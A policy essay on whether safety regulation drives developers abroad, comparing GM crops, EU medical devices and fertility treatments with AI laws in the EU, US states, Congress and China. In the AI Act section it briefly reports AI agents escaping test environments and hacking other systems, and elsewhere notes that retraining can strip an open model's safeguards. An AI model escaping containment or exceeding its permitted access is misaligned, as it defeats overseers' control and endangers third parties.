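The German chemical company BASF announced in January 2012 that it would move the headquarters of its plant science business from Limburgerhof, Germany, to Raleigh, North Carolina. eFeedLink (2012) reports that BASF cut its Limburgerhof staff from 157 to 11 and closed two smaller sites, in Gatersleben, Germany, and Svalöv, Sweden, which had a combined 63 jobs. Europe lost about 140 jobs overall, so some of these posts probably moved to other European sites.

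BASF stopped developing and selling crops meant only for cultivation in Europe. It kept development work in Ghent and Berlin as well as Raleigh, and continued with approvals it had already applied for, according to Potato Business' *BASF to concentrate plant biotechnology activities on main markets in America*. The company therefore left one market and relocated part of its work.

Later figures can make BASF's move look larger than it was. BASF (2013) reported employing about 950 people in Research Triangle Park, near Raleigh, where it was opening new greenhouses and laboratories. But the site was also the headquarters of its North American crop protection business, and only a small fraction of those jobs could have come from Europe.

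### Consumers or regulators?

BASF's own explanations differed in emphasis. In Deutsche Welle's *Giving in?* (2012), the board member Stefan Marcinowski blamed a lack of acceptance among consumers, farmers and politicians and did not mention approval rules. Peter Eckes, who ran the plant science business, blamed both "the socio-political climate and the regulatory conditions", according to ISAAA's *BASF European Operations to Move to U.S* (2012). (ISAAA is an organisation that promotes modified crops.)

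BASF's decisions support Marcinowski's account. The company dropped the products that depended on European farmers and kept those it could sell in the Americas and Asia. It also kept its laboratories in Ghent and Berlin, which a company mainly trying to escape European research rules would have moved. The timing fits too, since support for modified food in the EU had fallen from 50% in 1996 to 26% in 2010, although the EU had gained members in between.

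Amflora, BASF's modified potato, is a less clear example. It produced starch for industrial customers, so shoppers' dislike of modified food should have mattered less. BASF spent 13 years getting it approved, and opposition in Germany was so strong that its test sites needed constant guards. Regulators and protesters had delayed the potato by more than a decade before BASF could find out whether it would sell.

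If consumer rejection was keeping trials away, trials should have recovered as people became less worried. In Ichim's surveys, the share of EU citizens worried about modified ingredients in food fell from 63% in 2005 to 27% in 2019, and trials continued to disappear. However, modified ingredients kept nearly the same rank among food worries, seventh of 14 in the first survey and eighth of 15 in the last, so the percentage may have fallen because the surveys asked the question differently. The fall is therefore weak evidence that Europeans had changed their minds.

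Consumer rejection and regulation are also hard to separate, because politicians who block approvals are often responding to voters. Rejection probably explains most of BASF's decision to drop crops for Europe, since a quicker approval would have been worth little without willing buyers. If many people want to use an open model, a safety duty would not reduce that demand, so the developer would have more reason to comply than BASF had.

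### The price of approval and the seed companies

Approval costs can also change an industry without making anyone relocate. In 2011 the consultancy Phillips McDougall asked the six largest crop developers what it cost to bring a new modified trait, such as insect resistance, to market. ISAAA's *Getting a Biotech Crop to Market* (2011) reports $136 million and 13.1 years from discovery to launch. Only about a quarter of the money, roughly $34 million, went on regulation, according to UC Weed Science, a University of California blog.

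AgbioInvestor's *Time and Cost of New Agrochemical Product Discovery, Development and Registration* reports that a similar survey in 2022 found the total had fallen by $21 million, but the time had risen to 16.5 years. Both surveys relied on figures from companies that would benefit from lighter rules. *Compliance Costs for Regulatory Approval of C4 Rice* estimates that getting one modified rice approved in 13 Asian countries would cost $18.8 million, about 16% of its research and development costs. This is a projection for a crop that the study assumed would be ready in 2035, but it also suggests that regulation accounts for a minority of the total.

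Costs like these favour large companies and widely grown crops, because a developer pays about the same to get a trait approved whether farmers plant it on a thousand hectares or ten million. Before 2000, public institutions brought a few modified crops to market, including a papaya from the US Department of Agriculture and a flax from the University of Saskatchewan. By 2019, canola, maize, cotton and soybeans covered more than 98% of the land planted with modified crops. In Europe, Lheureux and Menrad found that large companies had concentrated their trials on major crops, while public institutions tested a much wider range.

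The surveys also suggest that the industry became more concentrated. Six companies supplied the figures in 2011: BASF, Bayer, Dow, DuPont, Monsanto and Syngenta. By 2022 only four remained, according to AgroPages, because Bayer had bought Monsanto, and Dow and DuPont had combined their seed businesses in a new company, Corteva. Approval costs are unlikely to be the main cause of these mergers, because the cost of developing a trait was falling during that decade. The longer wait may have contributed, since a company needs other income to survive 16 years without sales from a new product. But seed companies also merge to combine patents, sales networks and pesticide businesses, and nobody has isolated the effect of regulation.

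### Medical devices and the queue for assessment

The closest parallel to an evaluation duty for AI models is the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which took effect in May 2021. Europe had long required independent organisations, called notified bodies, to assess all but the lowest-risk devices before sale. The regulation tightened this system after a French company, Poly Implant Prothèse, filled breast implants with industrial silicone. Manufacturers now need stronger clinical evidence, and notified bodies had to requalify under stricter standards. Manufacturers cannot sell these devices without a certificate from a notified body, so the evaluation duty works much like an approval duty.

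The EU had too few assessors, known as notified bodies, for the work the law created. Only about 20 had qualified when it took effect. By October 2022, according to the European Commission, manufacturers had submitted about 8,000 applications and received about 2,000 certificates. In 2023 the EU postponed the deadlines for devices with old certificates from May 2024 to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the device's risk. This prevented shortages but let older devices stay on sale for years without meeting the new standard. The backlog therefore delayed the safety benefit as well as the products. Outside testing of open models could have the same problem if qualified testers were scarce.

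Some manufacturers withdrew products rather than pay to certify them again. Devices that sell in small numbers were most at risk of withdrawal, and doctors who treat children's heart conditions warned that they were losing specialised equipment. Such losses can make patients less safe even if every remaining device improves. Withdrawals are hard to count because for years Europe had no complete public register of devices.

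New products also began to reach Europe later. In a 2022 survey by MedTech Europe, the industry's trade association, about half of the manufacturers said they were giving the EU lower priority for the first approval of new devices, or planned to. The association wants lighter rules, so it has an interest in such answers, but the change is plausible. Companies had often launched in Europe first because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) demanded more evidence for high-risk devices. The advantage of launching in Europe shrank once approval there became slower and less predictable.

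A manufacturer that launches a device first in the United States is not moving to a careless jurisdiction, because the FDA also reviews high-risk devices before sale. The relative hazard of launching there may therefore be close to one or even below it. The European rule is market-based, so it still applies once the device goes on sale in Europe. European patients wait longer for the device, and the first patients exposed to the risks of a new device are now more often American.

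In December 2025 the Commission proposed to simplify the regulation. Among other changes, it would abolish the five-year limit on certificates and have notified bodies review devices periodically, according to their risk. The proposal responds to real delays, but it does not show that outside assessment was a mistake, because the Commission wanted to keep assessment for risky devices and make it less repetitive.

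### Treatments in search of a permissive country

A few people have deliberately taken risky work to places with fewer rules. In 2016 John Zhang, a fertility doctor in New York, announced the birth of a boy after mitochondrial replacement. In this procedure, doctors move the mother's main genetic material into a donor's egg with healthy mitochondria. Mitochondria supply a cell with energy and carry some genes of their own, which children inherit from their mothers. Zhang's team prepared the embryo in New York and transferred it to the mother in Mexico, where, Zhang told *New Scientist*, "there are no rules".

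The US rule Zhang avoided was much stricter than a safety duty. Since late 2015 Congress had barred the FDA from considering applications for treatments of this kind, so no amount of testing could have made the procedure legal there. Britain had legalised it under licence the same year. In July 2025 doctors in Newcastle reported the births of eight babies after treatment under that system, along with data on the children's health. The British approach took a decade, but it produced information that a single procedure abroad could not.

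Embryo editing, which changes genes that a child would pass on, may follow a similar path. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in November 2025 that Preventive, a San Francisco start-up, had been looking for countries that allow it, including the United Arab Emirates. Preventive had not yet moved, and here too the obstacle in the United States is a prohibition.

These numbers are small compared with the thousands of devices in Europe's queue. For most products, a few departures would not outweigh the benefit of a rule that everyone else follows. Suppose a rule halves the harm each clinic causes, and 99 of 100 clinics stay and follow it. If the last clinic moves abroad, its harm has to grow more than fiftyfold before total harm rises. A failed fertility treatment is terrible for one family, but it cannot cause harm on that scale. A single open model could do so if it gave people everywhere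 a dangerous ability they did not already have. For such products, a government should worry less about how many developers leave than about what the most reckless developer could release.

### Do clear rules attract firms?

Cambridge, Massachusetts, is the usual example of a place that regulated early and prospered. In 1976 Harvard planned a new laboratory for recombinant DNA research, which combines genes from different organisms. Residents feared that dangerous microbes would escape. The city council halted the riskier experiments while a board of ordinary citizens studied the risks. In February 1977 the council passed an ordinance that let the work continue under safety rules. Federal guidelines applied mainly to federally funded research, but the city's rules also covered private companies.

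The ordinance applied only in Cambridge, so a company could have avoided it by crossing the river to Boston. Biogen opened a laboratory in Cambridge in 1982, many others followed, and the city became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology. The rules did not keep the industry out, but it is much less certain whether they helped. After a bitter public argument, companies may have valued knowing what the city would allow. They also wanted to be near Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which would have attracted them under almost any tolerable rule, and there is no way to observe how the industry would have grown in Cambridge without the ordinance.

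Levine's survey offers a slightly better test. By 2006 Massachusetts had passed a law confirming that embryonic stem cell research was legal but had not funded any, while New Jersey had. Stem cell scientists were more likely than other biomedical researchers to name Massachusetts among their three preferred states, by a margin of 35%, compared with 11% for New Jersey. Comparing the two groups controls for some of Massachusetts's general appeal, since other biologists also like working near Harvard, but not for Harvard's new stem cell institute, which particularly appealed to stem cell scientists. The law was also both clear and permissive, and scientists may have cared only that it permitted the research.

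Uncertainty seems to cause harm of its own. Levine conducted a later survey after a lawsuit had briefly stopped federal funding for embryonic stem cell research. According to Georgia Tech, scientists reported substantial damage from not knowing what the government would support, including those who worked with less contentious stem cells. Researchers and companies may cope better with a known rule than an unpredictable one, as with the New York start-ups that raised more money after the BitLicense.

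Europe's field trials of modified crops show that clearer rules are not always enough to revive development. CORDIS's *EU sees marked decrease in GM crop field trials* reports that a 2003 European Commission study attributed the decline in trials mainly to the unclear legal situation. If that was right, trials should have recovered once the EU's new directive replaced the old one in October 2002. Ichim's figures imply that developers filed roughly 70 notifications a year until 2013 and only about ten a year after that. The earlier rate was close to the 61 notifications of 2001 and far below the level of the late 1990s. The directive set out how to apply for a trial, but it could not ensure that governments would approve the crop afterwards or that farmers would plant it. In 2018 European farmers still had only one modified crop available, an insect-resistant maize that the EU had first approved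 twenty years earlier.

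## Rules on open models in Europe and the United States, and how developers responded

By December 2026 the European Union and three American states had passed safety laws for the most advanced AI models. None of these laws requires developers to get permission before publishing a model's weights, so they should drive away fewer developers than Europe's freeze on genetically modified crops did. No AI developer is known to have relocated because of them, but the laws are new and do not cover many open models.

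### The EU AI Act

The AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, began on August 2, 2025. Developers must have a copyright policy, publish a summary of their training data, and prepare technical documents for regulators and for companies that build on the model.

Stricter duties apply to models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 computational operations. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, for example because of its abilities or its number of users. Once a model meets the threshold, or the developer learns that it will, the developer has two weeks to notify the Commission. The developer must also reduce the risks, protect the model from theft, report serious incidents and test the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses.

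Developers of open models don't have to prepare the technical documents unless the model poses systemic risk. Meta says Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, which puts it above the threshold for systemic risk. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open model, is probably below it. The model has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so a standard estimate of six operations per active parameter per token gives about 3.3 × 10^24. A capable foreign model can therefore fall outside the evaluation duty if its training used little enough computation.

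The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 narrow the exemption further. The developer can't charge for the model, and the licence must let anyone use, change and share it. Llama's licence fails this test because companies with very large user numbers need separate permission from Meta. Under the guidelines, someone who modifies another developer's model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than about a third of the computation that went into the original. Retraining a model to remove its safeguards takes far less, so the person who does it has no duties under this part of the Act.

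These duties apply to models placed on the EU market, which under the guidelines includes models offered for download. If a developer clearly excludes the EU, the duties pass to any company that builds the model into a product and sells it there.

To help developers comply, the Commission also published a voluntary code of practice in July 2025. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) reports that the code advises developers of both open and closed models to adopt core safety measures before release. Open models are difficult to monitor after release, so the code emphasises early safeguards, clear documentation and warnings to companies that build on the model. Mistral, a French developer of open models, committed to the code. Meta refused to sign, citing legal uncertainty, but the Act still binds it.

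The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on August 2, 2026. It can demand information, evaluate models itself, order a developer to withdraw a model and fine it up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. On December 4 Reuters reported, citing Bloomberg, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. No similar case against an open-model developer is publicly known. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

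### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. Its main requirements are that developers publish risk assessments and safety disclosures, report incidents, and protect employees who raise concerns (Center Forward, 2026). The law applies to developers who train a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

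SB 53 has no exemption for open models. It defines deploying a model to include letting others copy or modify it, which covers publishing the weights. But its threshold for training computation is high enough to exclude many open models. Training Llama 3.1 405B took 38% of the computation needed to reach it.

California's SB 53 leaves developers to design their own safety practices. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains that the law relies on companies to manage risks and disclose their evidence, and gives government bodies the power to check their claims. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* points out that much of SB 53 makes compulsory what major companies already claimed to do. If those claims were true, these requirements added little to their costs. Project Liberty's *The AI safety law that Big Tech supported* reports that the largest companies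 mostly wanted to avoid different rules in every state, while the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill because it feared the bill would hurt start-ups.

New York's legislature first passed a much stricter law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. It would have banned the release of models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators amend it. The amendment, signed in March 2026, weakened the law to bring it into line with California's, removing the ban and cutting the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. IAPP's *The new frontier* calls this alignment with California a "Sacramento Effect". From January 1, 2027, large developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours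 and file a statement of ownership with a new state office.

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's AI law on July 6, 2026, and Dougherty (2026) reports in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* that it follows the laws of California and New York. The law requires an annual independent audit of developers' safety practices, according to Edinger (2026) in *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*. California and New York have no such requirement. The audit is closer to an evaluation duty than anything in SB 53, though checking a company's practices is different from testing each model.

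These laws have support even from a think tank that usually favours free markets. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes too quickly for detailed rules.

A developer would gain little by leaving New York or California. New York's law covers any model that a company develops, deploys or operates even partly in the state, and California's SB 53 defines a frontier developer by what it trains, regardless of where it is based. Courts have not settled how far a state's law can reach beyond its borders. Developers also have fewer states to move to, since CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks and lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

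Obeying several laws at once may also cost companies less than they feared. According to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026), all three states let developers meet some duties by following substantially equivalent federal standards. OpenAI had asked California for something similar in August 2025.

### The White House accord

The US federal government relies on voluntary commitments. On September 29, 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. According to Reuters, six of them (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Two of the six, Meta and Nvidia, have published open models. The administration plans to set minimum standards for internal controls by the end of January 2027.

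A voluntary accord has no statutory fines and places no duties on foreign developers who haven't signed it. In practice, though, American companies may face something stricter. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that requiring developers to get approval before release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. An informal approval system could be worse than a written one for a developer choosing where to work, because nobody can look up what it requires.

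### Three federal proposals

In early December 2026, Congress had three major proposals before it, none of which had become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, unlike a draft that senators were negotiating in September, which Stan (2026) described in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

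| Proposal | Who would test models | What could stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | A government order against a dangerous model |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Lack of approval, which every advanced model would need |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Failure to meet government safety standards, or an order from the Commerce Secretary |

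The FRONTIER Act is the lightest, with no binding federal safety standards. The July 2026 version would have required large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026). It would have covered development and deployment "in interstate and foreign commerce" (U.S. House of Representatives, *The FRONTIER Act*), so developers could not have avoided it by moving to another state.

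The July version also changed which developers the rules would cover. An earlier federal draft, the Great American AI Act, kept the states' threshold of 10^26 operations but applied only to developers above a minimum revenue, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objected that a well-funded laboratory with no revenue could train a frontier model and have no duties under the draft. FRONTIER removed the revenue minimum for its basic duties and counted spending on AI development for its other duties. This matters for open models because a developer that gives its weights away may earn little from them.

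The SAFE AI Act would go much further. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline on November 19 and draft text on December 2. According to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the bill would include civil penalties and emergency powers against models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Hashim and colleagues describe a draft in which the government would test models before companies released them or used them internally, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people. The emergency powers would take effect almost immediately, and most other measures after 18 months.

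The draft's effect on open models is disputed. A developer could still publish weights if the model passed its tests, so the draft might formally treat open models like any others. However, two parts of the draft could be much harder on open models. No open model could meet the government's safety standards if they required a developer to monitor a model after release or shut it down. Liability could have a similar effect if it covered copies that strangers had modified. A developer facing that risk would probably keep its weights private before it considered moving abroad, since it would still want American customers.

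An earlier bill prohibited developers from deploying a covered model, "including open-source release", unless they took part in a federal testing programme, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The minimum penalty was $1 million a day.

### Threats to leave Europe

OpenAI made the best-known threat to leave. In May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters in London that the company would try to comply with the AI Act but would stop operating in the EU if it couldn't. He was concerned that the draft might class systems such as ChatGPT as high-risk. Two days later he wrote that OpenAI had "no plans to leave".

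OpenAI then expanded in Europe, announcing a Dublin office that September and later opening others, including in Paris and Munich. In 2025 it signed the code of practice. Its threat had been to leave the European market rather than to move development out of Europe, since its headquarters and most of its researchers were in San Francisco.

The draft Act that Altman criticised changed before it became law. OpenAI lobbied against treating general-purpose models as high-risk by default, and the final Act created a separate set of duties for them. Nobody can know whether OpenAI would have stayed under the earlier draft, so its staying doesn't show that he was bluffing.

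European companies warned about relocation more directly. In June 2023, more than 150 executives from companies including Siemens, Renault and Airbus predicted in an open letter that the draft Act could lead innovative companies to move their activities abroad and investors to withdraw. Mistral had started in Paris two months earlier, when the Act was already under negotiation. It joined the campaign for lighter rules, and in July 2025 its chief executive signed another letter asking the EU to postpone parts of the Act for two years. Mistral committed to the code of practice that same month and kept its headquarters in Paris.

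Mistral's flagship models became more open as the EU's AI Act took effect. The company kept the first Mistral Large closed in February 2024 and released Large 2 that July under a licence that allowed only research and other non-commercial use. In December 2025, four months after the Act's duties for developers began, it released Large 3 under a licence that also allowed commercial use. In late October 2026, after the Commission gained its enforcement powers, Mistral published the weights of the trillion-parameter Large 4. The Act probably didn't cause this, and competition from Chinese open models is a likelier reason. Mistral also kept some other models closed, but the trend in its flagship models is the opposite of what the relocation argument predicts for a European developer of open models.

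### Meta's missing Llama models

Meta withheld its open multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text, from the EU. It announced the decision in July 2024, blaming an unpredictable regulatory environment. When Llama 3.2 came out that September, its licence did not grant people living in the EU or companies based there rights to the multimodal versions. Llama 4, released in April 2025, had the same restriction. Europeans could still use products that other companies had built with these models, and Meta still offered the smaller text-only Llama 3.2 models in Europe.

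Meta's dispute was mainly about data protection. It wanted to train models on public Facebook and Instagram posts, and in June 2024 the Irish regulator asked it to pause its plans to use those of Europeans. Meta said it would release the multimodal models in the United Kingdom, which has a very similar data protection law but a regulator that Meta considered clearer. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models were still more than a year away. The case is therefore good evidence that regulatory uncertainty can lead a company to withhold an open model from a territory, but it doesn't show much about the effect of safety duties.

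The licence mainly restricted law-abiding European companies, since anyone willing to ignore it could download a copy. Those companies could instead use models such as Pixtral, an open multimodal model that Mistral published two weeks before Llama 3.2. Pixtral would have appeared anyway, so it does not count towards the displacement rate. But a company that switched from Llama to Pixtral moved to a European supplier that had to follow EU law.

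The model Europe lost was not necessarily the safer one. Özcan and colleagues criticise Meta for publishing Llama 4 without any public assessment against its own safety framework, and Mistral for having only a framework for moderating user input, with no further testing of its models' abilities.

### Warnings over California's vetoed bill

SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in August 2024, would have imposed heavier duties than SB 53. Developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train would have needed a safety plan, outside audits and the ability to shut a model down while they still controlled it. The state could have sued developers whose models caused severe harm.

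OpenAI warned that the bill would lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave California. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote it, replied that it covered any company doing business in the state, wherever its headquarters were, so leaving would achieve nothing. Wiener was right about companies that wanted Californian customers. But a founder could still have chosen another state because they disliked California's politics or mistakenly believed that moving would help.

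Yaël Ossowski of the Consumer Choice Center, an advocacy group, came closest to making the full relocation argument. Quoted in LegalReader, Ossowski feared that the bill would push AI development "out to countries and jurisdictions more willing to embrace it". Many other critics expected developers to withhold open models. New America's *What U.S. Policymakers Should Know about California’s and Colorado’s AI Legislation* suggested that the bill could lead to more closed development by a few institutions. Researchers quoted by Reason thought developers would publish fewer open models, which would harm the researchers' own work. Mozilla, in a joint comment with Hugging Face and the research group EleutherAI, warned of serious harm to the open-source community.

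Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024, so nobody found out who was right. In his veto message, he criticised the bill for lacking an empirical analysis of where AI was heading. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher who had campaigned against the bill, quoted that passage approvingly in *A victory for innovation and open source*.

In July 2024, Elon Musk said that X and SpaceX would move their headquarters from California to Texas, but he blamed a new state law about schools and students' gender identity, not AI regulation. A month later Musk, who also ran the AI company xAI, said California should probably pass SB 1047, the state's AI safety bill.

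### Changing the bill instead of leaving

Companies and open-source developers have often found it easier to change a rule than to avoid it. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that SB 53 lost safety and liability provisions after industry lobbying. In August 2025, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch a political fund with more than $100 million to support candidates who favoured lighter AI rules. The fund later campaigned against Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act.

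Smaller projects without that kind of money have also won changes. *Supporting Openness & Safety* (Slater, 2026) describes a law California passed in 2025 that required operating systems to ask for users' ages and pass an age range on to apps. The law suited Apple and Microsoft, which control their systems and have accounts for their users, but volunteers who maintain versions of Linux, a free operating system, may have no user accounts. Developers warned that smaller projects might have to stop serving users in states with such laws.

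California's legislators revised the law so that it no longer treats people as operating-system providers if they distribute software under terms that let others copy, share and modify it. The law does not cover contributors of individual components either. Colorado took a similar approach. California's revision removed a reason for developers to withdraw from the state, while leaving the duty on the companies best able to carry it out.

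The example concerns age checks, and copying the solution for dangerous AI models would be risky because developers' knowledge differs in the two cases. Someone who writes part of an operating system has no special knowledge of its users' ages, but the developer of an open model is in the best position to test it before release. Slater argues that duties should match what each person knows and controls, and does not ask for a blanket exemption. By that standard, a lawmaker could require developers to test a model before release without making them monitor every copy afterwards.

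A similar conflict arose over California's AI Transparency Act, a law on labelling AI-generated content. It required developers to revoke the licence of anyone who removed a model's labelling features. Open-source licences are permanent, so a developer who had published a model under one could not comply. GitHub joined Hugging Face, Mozilla and the German developer Black Forest Labs in asking for a narrow amendment that would keep the law's aim but change the part that conflicted with open licences.

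### The record since the laws took effect

There is no well-documented case of an AI developer moving its headquarters, staff or development work out of California because of SB 53, or out of the EU because of the AI Act. Nobody appears to have studied the question systematically, so a small start-up could have left unnoticed. Founders who set up elsewhere from the beginning would be even harder to find.

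The period without known departures is also short. By early December 2026, SB 53 had been in force for eleven months, and the Commission had been able to enforce the AI Act's duties for four months. New York's duties had not started. Companies left New York when the BitLicense application deadline passed, but companies that must build new offices and data centres could take years to move.

Departures from California around the start of 2026 would be hard to attribute to SB 53, the state's AI safety law, because they could also be responses to a proposed tax on billionaires. The tax would apply to people who lived in the state on January 1, 2026, the day SB 53 took effect. Some wealthy founders, including Google co-founder Larry Page, reportedly moved homes or businesses out of the state before that date.

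Developers have continued to publish open models under these laws. OpenAI released its first open language models since 2019 on August 5, 2025, three days after the EU's duties began. It had postponed the release for further safety tests, and it retrained a version on biology and cybersecurity to see how dangerous an attacker could make it. Amazon published Ergo on December 1, 2026. These releases do not show how many others the laws discouraged, and the release of a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations is not evidence of how burdensome SB 53's duties are.

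China's lead in open models is not evidence of relocation either. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) calls Chinese laboratories the global default for open-weight AI and proposes legal protection for American developers who publish weights. But DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, before the duties in SB 53 or the AI Act took effect. American companies had no binding federal safety duty to escape, and some kept their best models closed for commercial reasons. Legal protection might encourage more American releases, but given this timing, safety duties are unlikely to have caused the American decline in open models.

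### Chips, power, capital and staff

Other advantages probably matter more than current safety laws when a developer chooses a location. When Newsom signed SB 53, the governor's office noted that California had 32 of the 50 companies on Forbes's list of leading AI companies, and that Bay Area companies had received more than half of the world's venture capital for AI start-ups in 2024. A developer who left would have to persuade researchers to move and would be further from investors. These figures are from before the law took effect, so they help explain why companies were in California but cannot show how the law changed their plans.

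Developers already locate their computers far from their staff. In 2024 xAI built a supercomputer in a disused factory in Memphis, Tennessee, where it could get a building and power quickly, while many of its engineers stayed in the Bay Area. Anthropic, based in San Francisco, announced in November 2025 that it would build data centres in Texas and New York. New York's legislature had passed the original, stricter version of the RAISE Act five months earlier. The prospect of state regulation did not stop Anthropic from choosing New York, though it may have taken the bill into account.

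Moving abroad is harder. American export controls restrict sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, so a company that moved there to avoid a safety duty would lose easy access to them. The Gulf states have cheap energy and plenty of capital, but they too have needed American permission to import large numbers of advanced chips, so their appeal to developers depends on American policy as well as their own rules.

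Capital on the American scale has been harder to find in Europe, but money can cross borders more easily than a research team can. Mistral, for example, raised money from abroad without having to leave Paris. The American firm Lightspeed led its first funding round in June 2023, and the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML invested €1.3 billion in September 2025, after the AI Act's duties had begun.

These advantages make relocation an expensive way to avoid a $1 million fine or a few reports. They would be less likely to keep a developer from leaving if approval took a long time, because models become outdated within months and the developer could lose its place in the market. But moving abroad would not shorten the delay if the rule applied to every model offered in that market, regardless of where it was developed.

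## Are the likely destinations less careful?

The fourth premise of the relocation argument is that the foreign models would be more hazardous than the domestic releases they replace. Its defenders usually say that development would move somewhere "less careful", which could mean that the law there is weaker, that developers take fewer precautions, or that the models themselves are easier to misuse. These don't always go together. A country can strictly regulate what chatbots say about politics while ignoring their hacking capabilities, and a developer can hold back a model it considers dangerous even if the law doesn't require it to.

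China is the most important case. Its companies publish the best open models, so they are the most likely to fill a gap that an American or European developer leaves.

### What Chinese law checks

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect on August 15, 2023, two years before the EU's duties for general-purpose models. Under the measures, a company whose service could influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and file with the authorities. In practice, this covers most public chatbots. Companies wait for the regulator to accept the filing before they launch, so the process works much like an approval requirement.

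A 2024 technical standard, TC260-003, lists 31 risks that the assessment covers. Eight are violations of "core socialist values", such as inciting people to overthrow the state. Most of the others concern discrimination, unfair business practices and the infringement of people's rights. The company must prepare at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the model's answers to a sample of 1,000 must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions. Neither pass mark measures whether the model could help someone break into a computer network or make a pathogen.

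China's measures exempt organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public there, so a developer that only publishes weights appears to have no duty to file. DeepSeek and Moonshot must file for their public chatbots, but the filters around a chatbot do not come with the downloaded weights. CoinCentral's *DeepSeek Calls for Greater Transparency in China’s Growing AI Oversight* (2025) reports that researchers from DeepSeek and Alibaba called the filing system opaque and warned that exemptions for open-source AI could be risky without proper monitoring.

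The six-month delay to Baidu's ERNIE Bot therefore shows how China treats hosted services, not open models. Baidu unveiled the chatbot in March 2023 and opened it to everyone on August 31, about two weeks after the measures took effect. The final rules did not exist for most of that time, so later applicants may have had a shorter wait. The delay does suggest that Beijing will slow a leading company for the sake of control. Baidu published the weights of its ERNIE 4.5 models in June 2025.

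Chinese officials also have more power over open models than the measures give them. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) argues that the government could stop a company from publishing weights "through legal or other means", so it must have considered the risks of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 acceptable. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would change that judgment, because China already monitors its internet closely and the best open models need expensive hardware, but thinks a cyber threat to Chinese interests might. However, a government that considers only threats to its own interests could approve a model that is dangerous mainly to foreigners.

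### Export controls on open models

On October 16, 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the list of technologies that companies may not export freely. *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) describes a post explaining the draft by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV. According to the post, the thresholds for large models are training with more than 10^26 operations, more than 2 trillion parameters, or abilities among the world's top ten. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has roughly 3 trillion parameters, would exceed the parameter threshold.

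Under the draft, a company would have to register before exporting a listed technology. Open-source technology would get an automatic licence, which the post described as "immediate reporting and export", and the rules would not cover anything already public. So for most open models, the draft would require little more than filing a report. It would ban the export of models trained on what China classes as "core data".

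The post also said that DeepSeek and the Shanghai company MiniMax had registered and obtained the right to publish and license their technology overseas. Neither company immediately replied to requests for comment. If the post is accurate, registration took less than a week, which is hardly enough time for a thorough safety test.

The controls seem designed mainly to keep valuable data and technology in China. The draft is more relevant to safety where it would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict AI tools for finding software vulnerabilities. It is unclear whether officials would apply these limits to a general-purpose model that is good at hacking. If they did, China could block an open release that no current American statute would stop.

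Beijing had considered going further by limiting overseas access to China's most advanced models, including open ones. Commerce ministry officials discussed such limits that summer in meetings with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report. In May, Chinese legal experts had proposed a simple filing requirement for basic open-source tools, security reviews for more advanced ones, and a ban on publishing the most sensitive models or using them abroad.

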